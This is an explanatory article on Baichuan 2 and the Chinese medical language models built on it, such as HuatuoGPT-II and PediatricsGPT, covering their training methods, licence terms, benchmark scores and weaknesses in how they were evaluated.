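# Baichuan 2 as a base for Chinese medical and academic language models

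## What Baichuan 2 offered Chinese researchers in September 2023

Baichuan 2 is a pair of large language models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, from the Beijing company Baichuan Intelligence. The company released them at a conference in Beijing on 6 September 2023, according to MindSpore (2023), the software community around Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Wang Xiaochuan, a former chief executive of the search company Sogou, had founded Baichuan that April (JW Insights, *Chinese AI startup Baichuan announces open-source Baichuan 2*). University groups and hospitals in China later trained medical and other specialist models from Baichuan 2, the best known of which is HuatuoGPT-II.

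### Some terms

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model has open weights when its developer lets others download and alter its weights, subject to a licence, even if the training data stays secret. The European Open Source AI Index's *Baichuan* entry records that Baichuan 2's weights can be downloaded and that no information was found about its data sources.

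A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it may well continue a question with another question. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. People also use "base model" more loosely for any model that someone trains further to make another, and the resulting model is called a derived model.

Researchers can adapt a base model in several ways. Continued pre-training keeps the text-prediction task but uses new text, such as medical textbooks. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of instructions and desired answers. In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) describe the usual arrangement, in which the model receives both the instruction and the answer but is trained only to predict the answer.

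LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way of doing either kind of training. It freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and learns a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, where r is a small number such as 8, so that the layer's output becomes

h = W₀x + BAx

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix (4,096 is the internal width of Baichuan 2-7B), that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Memory use also falls, because the training software doesn't need to keep running statistics for the frozen part. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports reducing trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and GPU memory by a factor of three.

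### Building on LLaMA in spring 2023

Before Baichuan 2, Chinese medical models often started from LLaMA, Meta's family of open-weight models. One was BenTsao, which its makers at the Harbin Institute of Technology first called HuaTuo (it is unrelated to HuatuoGPT-II). Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* dates BenTsao's code repository to 31 March 2023.

In *HuaTuo (华驼)*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) took entries on diseases, drugs and symptoms from CMeKG, a Chinese medical knowledge graph, and used OpenAI's API to turn them into questions and answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, the smallest LLaMA model, on just over 8,000 of these. Five annotators with medical backgrounds then graded the models' answers from 1 to 3. For usability, meaning the medical expertise in an answer, LLaMA scored 1.21 and the new model 2.12. But Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on general instructions, scored 2.05,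 so most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer questions at all. The source material also had flaws. One sample entry in the paper, for the diabetes drug metformin, lists the tuberculosis drugs rifampicin and isoniazid among its ingredients.

LLaMA's larger handicap was its poor Chinese, which Wang and colleagues attributed to its mostly English training text. A rival model, DoctorGLM, already used the Chinese model ChatGLM-6B as its base instead. LLaMA's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, made matters worse. Cui and colleagues found fewer than a thousand Chinese characters in its vocabulary. It broke any other character into three or four raw bytes, each a separate token. One 28-character sentence became 35 tokens.

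Cui and colleagues fixed this by adding almost 18,000 new tokens to the vocabulary, which cut the same sentence to 16 tokens. A model needs many examples of a new token to learn it, so they continued pre-training on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, or 120 for the "Plus" versions, using up to 48 data-centre GPUs. A medical group that wanted to start from LLaMA could repeat this work, use their result, or use the original LLaMA unchanged. It also had to accept Meta's terms. On the page for its first model, Baichuan-7B, Baichuan advertised that LLaMA "completely prohibits commercial use" while Baichuan-7B allowed it.

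### What was in the release

Baichuan trained both sizes of Baichuan 2 from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens. In the company's technical report, *Baichuan 2*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) wrote that they believed this was the largest amount to date. Baichuan had trained its first-generation models on 1.2 trillion and 1.4 trillion tokens. The text for Baichuan 2 came from web pages, books, research papers and code, but the report does not identify the sources more specifically.

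Each size came as a Base and a Chat version. The company trained the Chat versions on more than 100,000 fine-tuning examples, then used reinforcement learning from human preferences, with safety training during the process. The Base versions probably mattered more to anyone planning a specialist model, since continued pre-training can weaken a chat model's fine-tuned behaviour. Base versions were not always available. Yang and colleagues note that the developers of ChatGLM 2-6B, an obvious Chinese alternative, had published only the chat model.

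The hardware demands suited a university laboratory. According to the documentation from Baichuan (2023), the 7B model takes up 14.0 gigabytes of GPU memory at normal precision and the 13B model 25.9. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces these to 5.1 and 8.6 gigabytes and lowers scores on general tests by one or two points. Those figures are for running the models, and training needs more memory. The company also supplied a sample of 10,000 conversations and a fine-tuning script with an option to switch on LoRA.

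A less common part of the release was a set of 11 intermediate checkpoints of the 7B model, copies saved after roughly 0.2 trillion to 2.4 trillion training tokens, which Baichuan offered for community research. Outsiders could use them to follow how an ability develops during training, which normally only the developer can see, though they were of little use to a hospital. Yang and colleagues used them to show that the 7B model was still improving when training stopped.

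### The tokenizer and the cost of Chinese text

Baichuan 2 has a vocabulary of 125,696 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA 2. The larger vocabulary leaves room to represent a whole Chinese word or phrase as one token. Yang and colleagues report a compression rate of 0.498 for Baichuan 2 and 1.037 for LLaMA 2, where lower is better, so Baichuan 2 needs less than half as many tokens for the same text.

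A model does its full computation for every token, so the number of tokens in a text largely determines how much time and money it takes to process, in training and in use. It also determines how much text the model can take in at once. Two later teams, each comparing its own model with others on different text, found that Baichuan 2's tokenizer needs roughly half as many tokens as Llama's for Chinese. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, from the video company Bilibili, divided the number of tokens by the length of the text and got 0.6137 for Baichuan 2 and 1.4563 for Llama. At those rates, a window of 4,096 tokens, the length on which Baichuan trained its models, holds about 6,700 Chinese characters with Baichuan 2's tokenizer and about 2,800 with Llama's, which matters for long patient records. *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives 3.64 bytes of Chinese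 per token for Baichuan 2 and 1.87 for Llama 2. The two tokenizers are close in English.

*Baichuan2-Sum* (2024), which describes a model for summarising Chinese dialogues, lists faster fine-tuning and lower memory use as advantages of Baichuan 2's tokenizer. It also says Baichuan 2 is nearly twice as fast as LLaMA 2, apparently based on the company's compression figures rather than timed tests.

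Baichuan 2's compression was much more of an advantage over LLaMA than over other Chinese models. ChatGLM 2 had a compression rate of 0.527 in Baichuan's own comparison, with a vocabulary half the size. Alibaba's Qwen, which later took Baichuan's place, was also competitive. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), published the same month, claims better compression in most languages than several rivals, including the first Baichuan, but does not compare Qwen with Baichuan 2. A drawback of a large vocabulary is that it needs more parameters. In the 7B model, the table that turns tokens into vectors takes about 515 million, while LLaMA 2's vocabulary would need 131 million.

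### The medical scores

Baichuan promoted the models for medicine and law from the start, and Yang and colleagues call them a suitable foundation for specialised work. They support this with scores on multiple-choice examinations. MCMLE uses questions from the medical licensing examination in mainland China, USMLE from its American counterpart, and MedMCQA from entrance examinations for Indian medical colleges. Another score averages the medical subjects in three general tests, including traditional Chinese medicine. Each prompt included five solved examples. The MCMLE and USMLE questions had five options, so guessing would score about 20 percent.

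| Model | MCMLE (China) | USMLE (US) | MedMCQA (India) | Medical subjects in general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.58 | 80.28 | 72.51 | 77.16 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Base | 61.62 | 40.38 | 42.86 | 59.33 |
| XVERSE-13B | 58.76 | 32.99 | 41.34 | 58.08 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Base | 54.93 | 32.68 | 41.73 | 56.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.92 | 53.81 | 56.25 | 61.17 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 45.53 | 26.24 | 30.22 | 44.54 |
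| Baichuan 1-13B-Base | 43.67 | 29.07 | 39.60 | 51.77 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B | 32.66 | 27.49 | 35.87 | 46.31 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 29.74 | 35.04 | 42.12 | 47.42 |

On the Chinese licensing questions, Baichuan 2-13B scored more than twice as high as LLaMA 2-13B, and the 7B model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B, one of the LLaMA models that Cui and colleagues had adapted for Chinese, scored only 32.66. For a group that had been building on LLaMA, switching to Baichuan 2 looked far more promising than adapting LLaMA further.

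On the Indian questions, which are in English, Baichuan 2-13B and LLaMA 2-13B score within a point of each other, and on the American ones GPT-3.5 Turbo leads Baichuan 2-13B by 13 points. Baichuan 2's advantage over the Western models seems to have been mainly in Chinese, including medical knowledge learned from Chinese text, and much less in general medical ability.

Even the scores in the Chinese column warrant caution. Baichuan ran the tests itself, with in-house tools. XVERSE-13B, another open model, was less than three points behind after training on little more than half as much text. The table omits Qwen, so the scores cannot establish that Baichuan 2 was the best Chinese base model available that September. Baichuan also did not disclose its training sources, so outsiders could not check for contamination (test questions in the training data), which inflates scores.

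Some outside evidence suggests that the company's testing was honest. Li and colleagues ran the Baichuan 2 models on three general examinations, two Chinese and one English, and got scores within about two points of the company's, but they did not repeat the medical tests. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that the models' knowledge is static and can be outdated or wrong, and they name medicine as a field where this matters.

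### The licence

Baichuan 2 was free, on terms that depended on who wanted it. All versions were "fully open to academic research". For commercial use, a firm had to e-mail an application to the company and meet conditions that Baichuan set out on the download page:

- its services, and those of its affiliates, had fewer than one million daily users;
- neither it nor its affiliates provided software or cloud services;
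- it would not pass its permission on to anyone else without Baichuan's consent.

A successful applicant received a worldwide permission at no charge, which it could not transfer and which Baichuan could revoke.

These conditions hardly mattered to university research groups, which could download the weights, train them further and publish their findings without asking permission. But the second condition excluded the firms best placed to turn a medical model into a product, such as suppliers of hospital software, whatever their size. A start-up that did qualify would still have to apply to Baichuan, another AI company, for permission that Baichuan could later withdraw. It would also stop qualifying once it reached a million daily users. The conditions applied equally to derivatives of Baichuan 2, so a company could not avoid them by training the model further.

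The company also asked users not to use the models in internet services without security review and official filing. Researchers could run laboratory experiments without these steps, but a public health chatbot would have required them.

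## How HuatuoGPT-II was built and tested

About ten weeks after Baichuan 2 came out, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented a medical model based on it in *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*. The group, from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, trained Baichuan 2-7B-Base and 13B-Base further to answer medical questions in Chinese. They chose Chinese healthcare because ChatGPT and GPT-4 did relatively poorly there, above all in traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), which includes herbs, acupuncture and diagnosis by syndrome and has its own licensing examinations.

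### The objection to two stages

Developers usually make a specialist model in two stages, continued pre-training to add knowledge and then supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues objected that this changes the training data abruptly twice. The first change is from general text to medical text in two languages and many styles, with punctuation errors and more serious flaws. The second is from that medical text to clean pairs of questions and answers. After each change, training can overwrite what the model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues also objected that each stage needs its own learning rate and batch size, and that anyone who changes the first stage has to run the second one again.

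*CareBot* describes a later Chinese and English medical model whose developers approached the same problem differently. They kept fine-tuning separate and split continued pre-training into two stages to smooth the transition from general to medical text.

### Rewriting five million documents

Chen and colleagues turned the medical documents into questions and answers too, so that all the training data had the same form and one training stage was enough.

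The HuatuoGPT-II team started with 1.1 terabytes of Chinese and English text and kept passages with a high density of words from medical dictionaries. They cut these into short segments, removed near-duplicates, and trained a classifier to filter out advertisements and other poor text. This left 5,252,894 documents, about 0.7 percent of the original text. Half of the documents came from books, and 42 percent were in English.

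ChatGPT then rewrote each document in two steps. It first wrote a Chinese question that the passage could answer. It then used the passage to answer that question in full, in Chinese, without mentioning the source text. This in effect also translated the English documents.

ChatGPT sometimes answered from its own knowledge instead of the passage, so the researchers added two checks. One measured vocabulary overlap by dividing the number of distinct terms in both the passage and the answer by the number in either. That measure cannot work across languages, so for the other check they trained a language model on examples that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. ChatGPT had to redo any answer that failed.

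The checks compared the answer with the passage, so they could not detect errors in the passage itself. The researchers trained HuatuoGPT-II only to predict answers, so it learned from ChatGPT's versions of the textbooks and papers rather than from the originals.

The group also added 142,000 real patient questions. These came from a collection of 26 million medical questions and answers that Wang, Li and colleagues assembled for *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset*. Several of them also worked on HuatuoGPT-II. The HuatuoGPT-II group took only the questions and had GPT-4 write new answers. They also mixed in general conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, because all the medical examples had only one question and one answer.

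### Priority sampling

Simply shuffling everything together could, the researchers feared, weaken the finished model's answers to users. They wanted it to meet the medical documents early and the patient questions late, with a gradual transition. So they gave every example x a priority π(x), and drew examples one at a time with probability

P_t(x) = π(x) / Σ π(y), summing over all y in D − S_t

D is the whole dataset and S_t is the set of examples drawn before step t, so the sum covers the examples not yet drawn. The priorities are powers of β, which the researchers set to 2 after trying other values.

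| Material | Chinese documents | English documents | Priority | Priority at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 640,621 | 394,490 | β⁵ | 32 |
| Research literature | 177,261 | 878,241 | β⁴ | 16 |
| Encyclopedias | 411,183 | 147,059 | β³ | 8 |
| Books | 1,802,517 | 801,522 | β² | 4 |
| Patient questions | 142,000 | none | 1 | 1 |

Suppose there were only 100 book passages, each with priority 4, and 100 patient questions, each with priority 1. The book passages would account for 400 of the total priority of 500, so the first example would have an 80 percent chance of coming from a book. The book passages would therefore run out faster. When 50 questions were left, only about 6 book passages would remain, and the next example would have about a two-in-three chance of being a question.

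With the real quantities, the effect is much stronger. About half of the earliest examples come from web pages, and well under 1 percent are patient questions. Half of the patient questions fall in roughly the last 4 or 5 percent of training. The researchers also ordered the documents from text they considered thin in knowledge, such as web pages, to dense text, such as textbooks.

Chen and colleagues' formula gives an even mixture when β = 1, because every priority is then equal. They write that β = 0 corresponds to mixed sampling, but at that value all the documents would have a priority of zero, so the model would see every patient question first, and the formula would then divide zero by zero. The error doesn't affect HuatuoGPT-II itself, but anyone repeating the comparison should use β = 1.

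Training the 7B model took eight Nvidia A100 GPUs about four days, or a little under 800 GPU-hours, which is within reach of a well-equipped university laboratory. That figure excludes rewriting the documents with ChatGPT, which took two requests per document, or more than ten million in total before any repeats. Later groups could avoid this expense because the team published all of its training data in June 2024, according to its project page, FreedomIntelligence's *HuatuoGPT2, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs* (2023).

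### The examinations

The researchers tested the models on 15 past papers from the Chinese licensing examinations, nine in TCM and six in Western clinical medicine. Because a model's training data might have included past papers, they added the national pharmacist examination of October 2023, which has a general pharmacy track and a TCM track with 480 questions each.

| Model | 15 past papers, average | 2023 pharmacy | 2023 TCM pharmacy | 2023 average |
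|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-II 13B | 68.0 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.3 |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 68.8 | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat (Alibaba) | 65.3 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 48.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-II 7B | 64.5 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 53.4 | 44.6 | 42.1 | 43.4 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 59.6 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| ChatGPT | 44.2 | 41.2 | 31.2 | 36.2 |

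The 13B model had the best average on the new examination, nine points above Baichuan's own chat model of the same size. With 960 questions, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about three points either way, so that gap is too large to be due to chance, but the leads of about two points over ERNIE Bot and Qwen-14B-Chat could easily be.

GPT-4 was clearly ahead in general pharmacy, but its TCM scores lowered its average. The past exam papers show the same split. On the six clinical papers, GPT-4 averaged 73.3 and HuatuoGPT-II 13B averaged 72.3. On the nine TCM papers, GPT-4 averaged 48.9 and HuatuoGPT-II 13B averaged 65.1. Almost all the examination evidence for Chen and colleagues' claim that their model outperforms GPT-4 in some respects therefore comes from TCM.

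The paper is inconsistent about the dates that make the new examination a fair test. It states that the group finished collecting data on 7 October and that the examination began on 21 October, but then states that the examination came first. The project page gives the correct order. If the dates are correct, the group's medical data cannot have included the examination questions, although it could have included similar ones from practice books.

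The past papers allow a rough check on contamination. HuatuoGPT-II 13B averaged 54.4 on the three TCM pharmacist examinations from 2017 to 2019 and scored 51.6 on the 2023 TCM track, a drop of about three points. Qwen-14B-Chat and ERNIE Bot dropped by about four points, and GPT-4 and Baichuan 2-13B-Chat by more than five. If HuatuoGPT-II had memorised old questions, it should have dropped more than the others. Its overall average fell much further, from 68.0 to 52.3, but this seems to be mostly because the pharmacist papers were harder.

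For comparison, BenTsao, the LLaMA model from Harbin, averaged 21.1 on the 15 past papers, about what guessing would give.

Results on seven sets of benchmark questions were more mixed. HuatuoGPT-II 13B did very well on two large collections of Chinese medical examination questions, scoring 63.3 on CMB and 69.0 on CMExam, against 50.9 and 54.9 for Baichuan 2-13B-Chat. The paper claims the best results among open models on benchmarks including MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval, three general tests from which the researchers took the medical questions. Their own table contradicts this:

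| Model | MMLU (English) | CMMLU (Chinese) | C-Eval (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 61.69 | 64.55 | 65.07 |
| HuatuoGPT-II 13B | 54.00 | 61.45 | 64.00 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 56.31 | 52.95 | 58.67 |

On the English questions from MMLU, the medical model scored two points below Baichuan's general chat model. This might reflect some of the forgetting that single-stage training was meant to prevent, though the medical model scored six points higher on another English test, drawn from American board examinations.

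### Physicians and GPT-4 as judges

Multiple-choice scores are a weak measure of how well a model answers a patient, so the group asked four licensed physicians to compare the 7B model's answers with those of four other models. The physicians saw the answers in random order, without the models' names, and judged them on accuracy, clarity, usefulness and human warmth. On single questions, they preferred HuatuoGPT-II to GPT-4 in 38 percent of cases, called 38 percent ties and preferred GPT-4 in 24 percent. In longer conversations, HuatuoGPT-II won 53 percent and lost 30 percent. Against Baichuan 2-13B-Chat, a model nearly twice its size, it won 63 percent and lost 18 percent.

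These results are impressive for a 7B model, but they measure preference between two answers, both of which could be unsafe. A physician skimming fluent text may also miss an error. Chen and colleagues warn against using the model for medical advice, and their examination scores support the warning, since the larger version got nearly half of the pharmacist questions wrong.

The researchers also had GPT-4 compare HuatuoGPT-II with a longer list of models, which is cheaper but risks bias. GPT-4 had written the answers to the 142,000 patient questions, so HuatuoGPT-II had learned partly to write like its judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports experiments in which language models used as judges favoured models trained on output from the judge or a related model.

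A similar bias may have affected these results. The physicians and GPT-4 both judged HuatuoGPT-II against the same four opponents, on single questions and in conversations, and GPT-4 gave it more wins than the physicians did in seven of the eight comparisons. On single questions against GPT-4's own answers, GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 58 percent and the physicians gave it 38 percent. The two agreed closely on single questions against Baichuan 2-13B-Chat, at 64 and 63 percent, so the bias can't explain the whole advantage. But the largest margins come only from GPT-4's judgments. It judged HuatuoGPT-II 7B better than Qwen-14B-Chat on 82 percent of single questions, and the physicians never compared those two.

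HuatuoGPT-II's advantage also shrank when GPT-4 graded responses against a correct answer. On 74 textbook cases, GPT-4's own responses averaged 4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for HuatuoGPT-II 7B and 4.43 for Baichuan 2-7B-Chat. The 13B version of HuatuoGPT-II scored no higher than Baichuan 2-7B-Chat.

One example in the paper suggests what the extra training could do. Asked in Chinese what OxyContin is, GPT-4 described Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic flu remedy made from duck liver and heart. Baichuan 2-7B-Chat made up an epilepsy drug and gave a chemical formula for it. HuatuoGPT-II correctly identified OxyContin as a strong opioid painkiller and mentioned the danger of addiction. The researchers chose the example, so it doesn't show how often the models make such mistakes.

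### Which parts of the recipe mattered

To test one-stage training, the researchers also trained Baichuan 2-7B-Base in the usual two stages on the same medical documents and patient questions. The one-stage model did better across the benchmarks and much better when GPT-4 judged its answers. In longer conversations, the two-stage model did worse than a version that was fine-tuned without first training on the medical documents, which is consistent with the researchers' concern that training on raw text could damage the model.

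However, the two-stage model learned from the original documents and the one-stage model from ChatGPT's rewritten ones. The one-stage model's better result could therefore come from its cleaner, all-Chinese text rather than from merging the stages. In smaller trials in other fields, also on Baichuan 2-7B-Base, the one-stage model led by a smaller margin, scoring 48.6 against 46.2 on English medical questions and 43.6 against 41.8 on American case law. The medical trial had 1,273 test questions, so its 2.4-point gap could be due to chance.

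In another experiment, the group used only 5 percent of the data and changed who answered the patient questions:

| Training of the 7B model | CMExam | 2023 pharmacy | 2023 TCM pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the data, answers by GPT-4 | 53.4 | 39.7 | 40.2 |
| 5% of the data, answers by ChatGPT | 52.6 | 40.0 | 39.8 |
| All the data, answers by GPT-4 | 65.8 | 47.7 | 47.5 |

Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker ChatGPT made almost no difference, so the model's examination knowledge probably did not come from GPT-4's answers. It can't have come mainly from ChatGPT either, because ChatGPT scored only 46.5 on CMExam. That leaves the medical documents and Baichuan 2's original training. The amount of data mattered a good deal. With 5 percent of it, the model scored below Baichuan 2-7B-Chat on both tracks of the pharmacist examination.

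### Baichuan 2 or the medical training?

Further medical training often does little to improve a general language model. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven public medical language models with the general models they were built from, using the best prompt for each model. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models were better in 12.1 percent of comparisons, statistically tied in 49.8 percent and worse in 38.2 percent. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an extended version of the same study, found similarly limited gains on questions about real clinical notes.

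HuatuoGPT-II's gains of 8 and 11 points over Baichuan's chat models on past examination papers look much better than that, perhaps partly because its training material was Chinese and closer to the examinations. But the main comparison was with the chat models, not the base models the group started from, so part of the gains may come from the chat models' fine-tuning being badly suited to examinations.

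Qwen-14B-Chat's scores give a stronger reason to doubt that Baichuan 2 explains the result. Chen and colleagues tested the model as Alibaba had released it, without adding any medical training, and it came within three points of HuatuoGPT-II 13B on the past papers and within two on the new examination. It scored nearly six points higher than Baichuan 2-13B-Chat on the past papers and seven points higher on the new examination. Training on five million rewritten documents had raised Baichuan 2 to slightly above the level of a general Chinese model of similar size.

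If Qwen-14B had gained as much from the same training, it would have become a considerably better medical model. But it might have gained less if it already knew more of what the documents contain. The main comparison can't show which would have happened, because the group trained no other base model of similar size on the same data. A 34B version built on Yi-34B scored higher, but it was also more than twice as large.

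## Other medical and academic models built on Baichuan weights

Other medical models were built on Baichuan's weights both before and after HuatuoGPT-II. Several used the first-generation models, Baichuan-7B and Baichuan-13B, so their results aren't evidence about Baichuan 2. But these models show that some Chinese groups had begun using Baichuan instead of LLaMA before Baichuan 2 came out.

### First-generation models

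The Shenzhen group behind HuatuoGPT-II had earlier built the 13B version of HuatuoGPT on a Chinese adaptation of LLaMA and the 7B version on Baichuan-7B. According to Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, the group trained the 7B version on answers from ChatGPT and real doctors, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also tested HuatuoGPT-7B and eight other models on 300 reports from a Beijing cancer hospital, asking each to condense a radiologist's findings into a short conclusion. Commercial models got the best automatic scores on all three types of scan. The researchers could not run HuatuoGPT-7B on some of the tests because three worked examples of the longest reports exceeded its limit of 4,096 tokens.

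Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) built *MedChatZH*, a model for traditional Chinese medicine from East China University of Science and Technology. They continued pre-training Baichuan-7B on more than 1,000 books on the subject, including the *Yellow Emperor's Canon of Internal Medicine*, then fine-tuned all its parameters on about 764,000 medical and 1.3 million general instructions. On webMedQA, a set of questions from Chinese health websites, MedChatZH scored 21.8 on ROUGE-L, compared with 17.7 for the 13B HuatuoGPT and 14.2 for BenTsao.

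ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can score lower than a wrong one in similar words. The test is also a weak measure of performance on TCM, which accounts for fewer than 5,000 of the 63,255 questions. The team did not train a version without the books, so it is unclear whether the books helped.

In *DISC-MedLLM*, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University set out to build a model that would question patients as doctors do, because ChatGPT tended to give a long answer straight away. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 420,000 real online consultations, keeping the doctors' information but removing slang and anything an AI doctor could not do, such as looking at a scan. They fine-tuned Baichuan-13B-Base on the rewritten consultations and on 50,000 questions and answers from a medical knowledge graph.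 In a second stage, they used about 2,000 examples of the behaviour they wanted, mixed with 1,000 general ones.

DISC-MedLLM beat the 13B HuatuoGPT by more than 10 percent on average on Chinese medical examination questions, but GPT-3.5 did better than both. Because that version of HuatuoGPT was built on LLaMA, the comparison can't separate the effect of the new training data from that of switching to Baichuan. The researchers also ran simulated consultations in which GPT-3.5 played the patient and GPT-4 graded the responses. DISC-MedLLM got the highest overall score, ahead of GPT-3.5.

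*Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Ophthalmology* (Luo, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatZOC, an eye-care model built on the first-generation Baichuan-13B even though Baichuan 2 was already available. The team developed it at Sun Yat-sen University's Zhongshan Ophthalmic Center between December 2023 and January 2024. They wanted a system that a hospital could run itself, without sending patient data to an outside company, and chose Baichuan-13B partly because it could run on a single V100, an older data-centre GPU.

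ChatZOC is a version of Baichuan-13B fine-tuned on a collection of eye-care material, most of it exchanges between patients and doctors at an eye centre. For each new question, the system retrieves the three most similar questions in the collection and gives the model their answers as background. Reviewers judged that 84.0 percent of ChatZOC's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 46.5 percent for the unmodified Baichuan-13B and 79.2 percent for GPT-4.

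The 300 test questions came from the same collection, although Luo and colleagues state that the models had not seen them before. ChatZOC scored 0.94 out of 1 on BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference answer, while no other model scored above 0.54, so the system may have retrieved near-copies of some reference answers. Baichuan-13B was also not clearly the best base model. It scored 0.48 in the reviewers' rankings, while the much smaller ChatGLM-6B scored 0.53, though the margins of error were wide.

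### A consultation model tried on people who felt ill

In *Customizing Large Language Models for Business Context*, Wang, Zhao and Sun (2023) propose a general method for adapting a model to professional uses such as customer support, legal assistance and sales, but they tested it only on medical consultation. They used LoRA to fine-tune Baichuan 2-13B-Chat into a model they call LLM-doctor. The training data combined records from Chunyu Doctor, a Chinese online consultation service, with about 177,000 questions and answers on diseases and medicines. The researchers used GPT-4 to rate the records for professionalism, clear explanation and emotional support, and kept 262,482 of the better ones.

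The researchers then recruited 2,000 people online who said they felt unwell and needed a doctor. Half consulted LLM-doctor and half consulted the unmodified Baichuan model. For comparison, they used 1,000 past consultations with human doctors from Chunyu. Hospital doctors rated the transcripts for accuracy and professionalism, and members of the public rated satisfaction and trust as if they had been the patients.

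| Average rating out of 100 | Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | LLM-doctor | Human doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| Professionalism | 67.8 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Satisfaction | 56.2 | 72.2 | 77.9 |
| Trustworthiness | 56.7 | 72.3 | 77.8 |

Much of the improvement probably came from a change in how the model conducted consultations. LLM-doctor asked for more information before making a diagnosis in 94.7 percent of consultations, compared with 6.2 percent for the unmodified model and 89.2 percent for the human doctors.

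The raters assessed transcripts rather than patient outcomes, and a good average can hide a few dangerous answers. The design also carried some risk. The researchers presented the service as an online doctor platform and disclosed only on the last page that the answers came from an AI model, so anyone who left early would have missed that notice and the accompanying advice to consult a human doctor.

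In a separate laboratory experiment, five doctors handled consultations with research assistants playing patients. They spent 53 percent less time on average when LLM-doctor drafted their replies, and 19 percent less when the unmodified model did. But each doctor saw the same patient profile three times, once without AI and once with each model. If the session without AI came first, familiarity with the case would explain some of the time saved.

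### PediatricsGPT

*PediatricsGPT* (2024) describes a paediatric model from Fudan University and Tencent's Youtu Lab. The team built it on Baichuan 2-7B-Base and 13B-Base, citing their "comprehensive potential among similar contenders", and did not train another base model for comparison. The main training dataset, PedCorpus, has about 300,000 instructions with answers. Nearly half come from paediatric textbooks, guidelines and a knowledge graph, and the rest from real consultations and existing medical datasets, which the team sampled and rewrote.

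Training had four stages, starting with continued pre-training on medical text and Chinese Wikipedia. Like the HuatuoGPT-II team, the developers worried about forgetting, but they chose nearly the opposite remedy. They turned some of their questions and answers into plain text, mixed them into pre-training, and kept the stages separate.

The second stage was supervised fine-tuning of all the parameters on general medicine and everyday instructions. The third taught the model to prefer one answer to another, using 15,556 paediatric examples. Each paired a preferred answer y⁺, which the team had reworded to sound more humane, with a poorer answer y⁻ from a weaker medical model. For each question x, training reduced the loss

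L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − μ log π(y⁺|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to an answer, and r(y) is how much the logarithm of that probability has risen since the stage began. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β and μ are constants. The first term falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other. That can happen even when both answers become less likely, so the second term directly rewards making the preferred one more likely.

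The last stage used LoRA with four sets of added matrices instead of one. Three specialise in different kinds of task, and a small routing network sets how much weight each gets for each input. The fourth is always active, to preserve general medical knowledge. This stage trained less than 1 percent of the parameters.

The team compared the models on 300 held-out examples for each of three tasks. The ROUGE-L scores were as follows:

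| Model | Medical knowledge | Diagnosis in conversation | Treatment advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PediatricsGPT-13B | 35.6 | 21.9 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4 | 32.2 | 21.5 | 36.7 |
| PediatricsGPT-7B | 31.1 | 19.9 | 31.3 |
| ChatGPT | 29.1 | 17.0 | 35.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-II 13B | 28.0 | 16.4 | 32.0 |
| DISC-MedLLM | 27.7 | 15.3 | 28.9 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 22.5 | 12.4 | 26.4 |

PediatricsGPT-13B outscored HuatuoGPT-II on all three tasks, and the 7B version did so on two. But PediatricsGPT, unlike HuatuoGPT-II, had trained on paediatric answers that probably resembled the reference answers in style, which would raise its scores on measures of word overlap.

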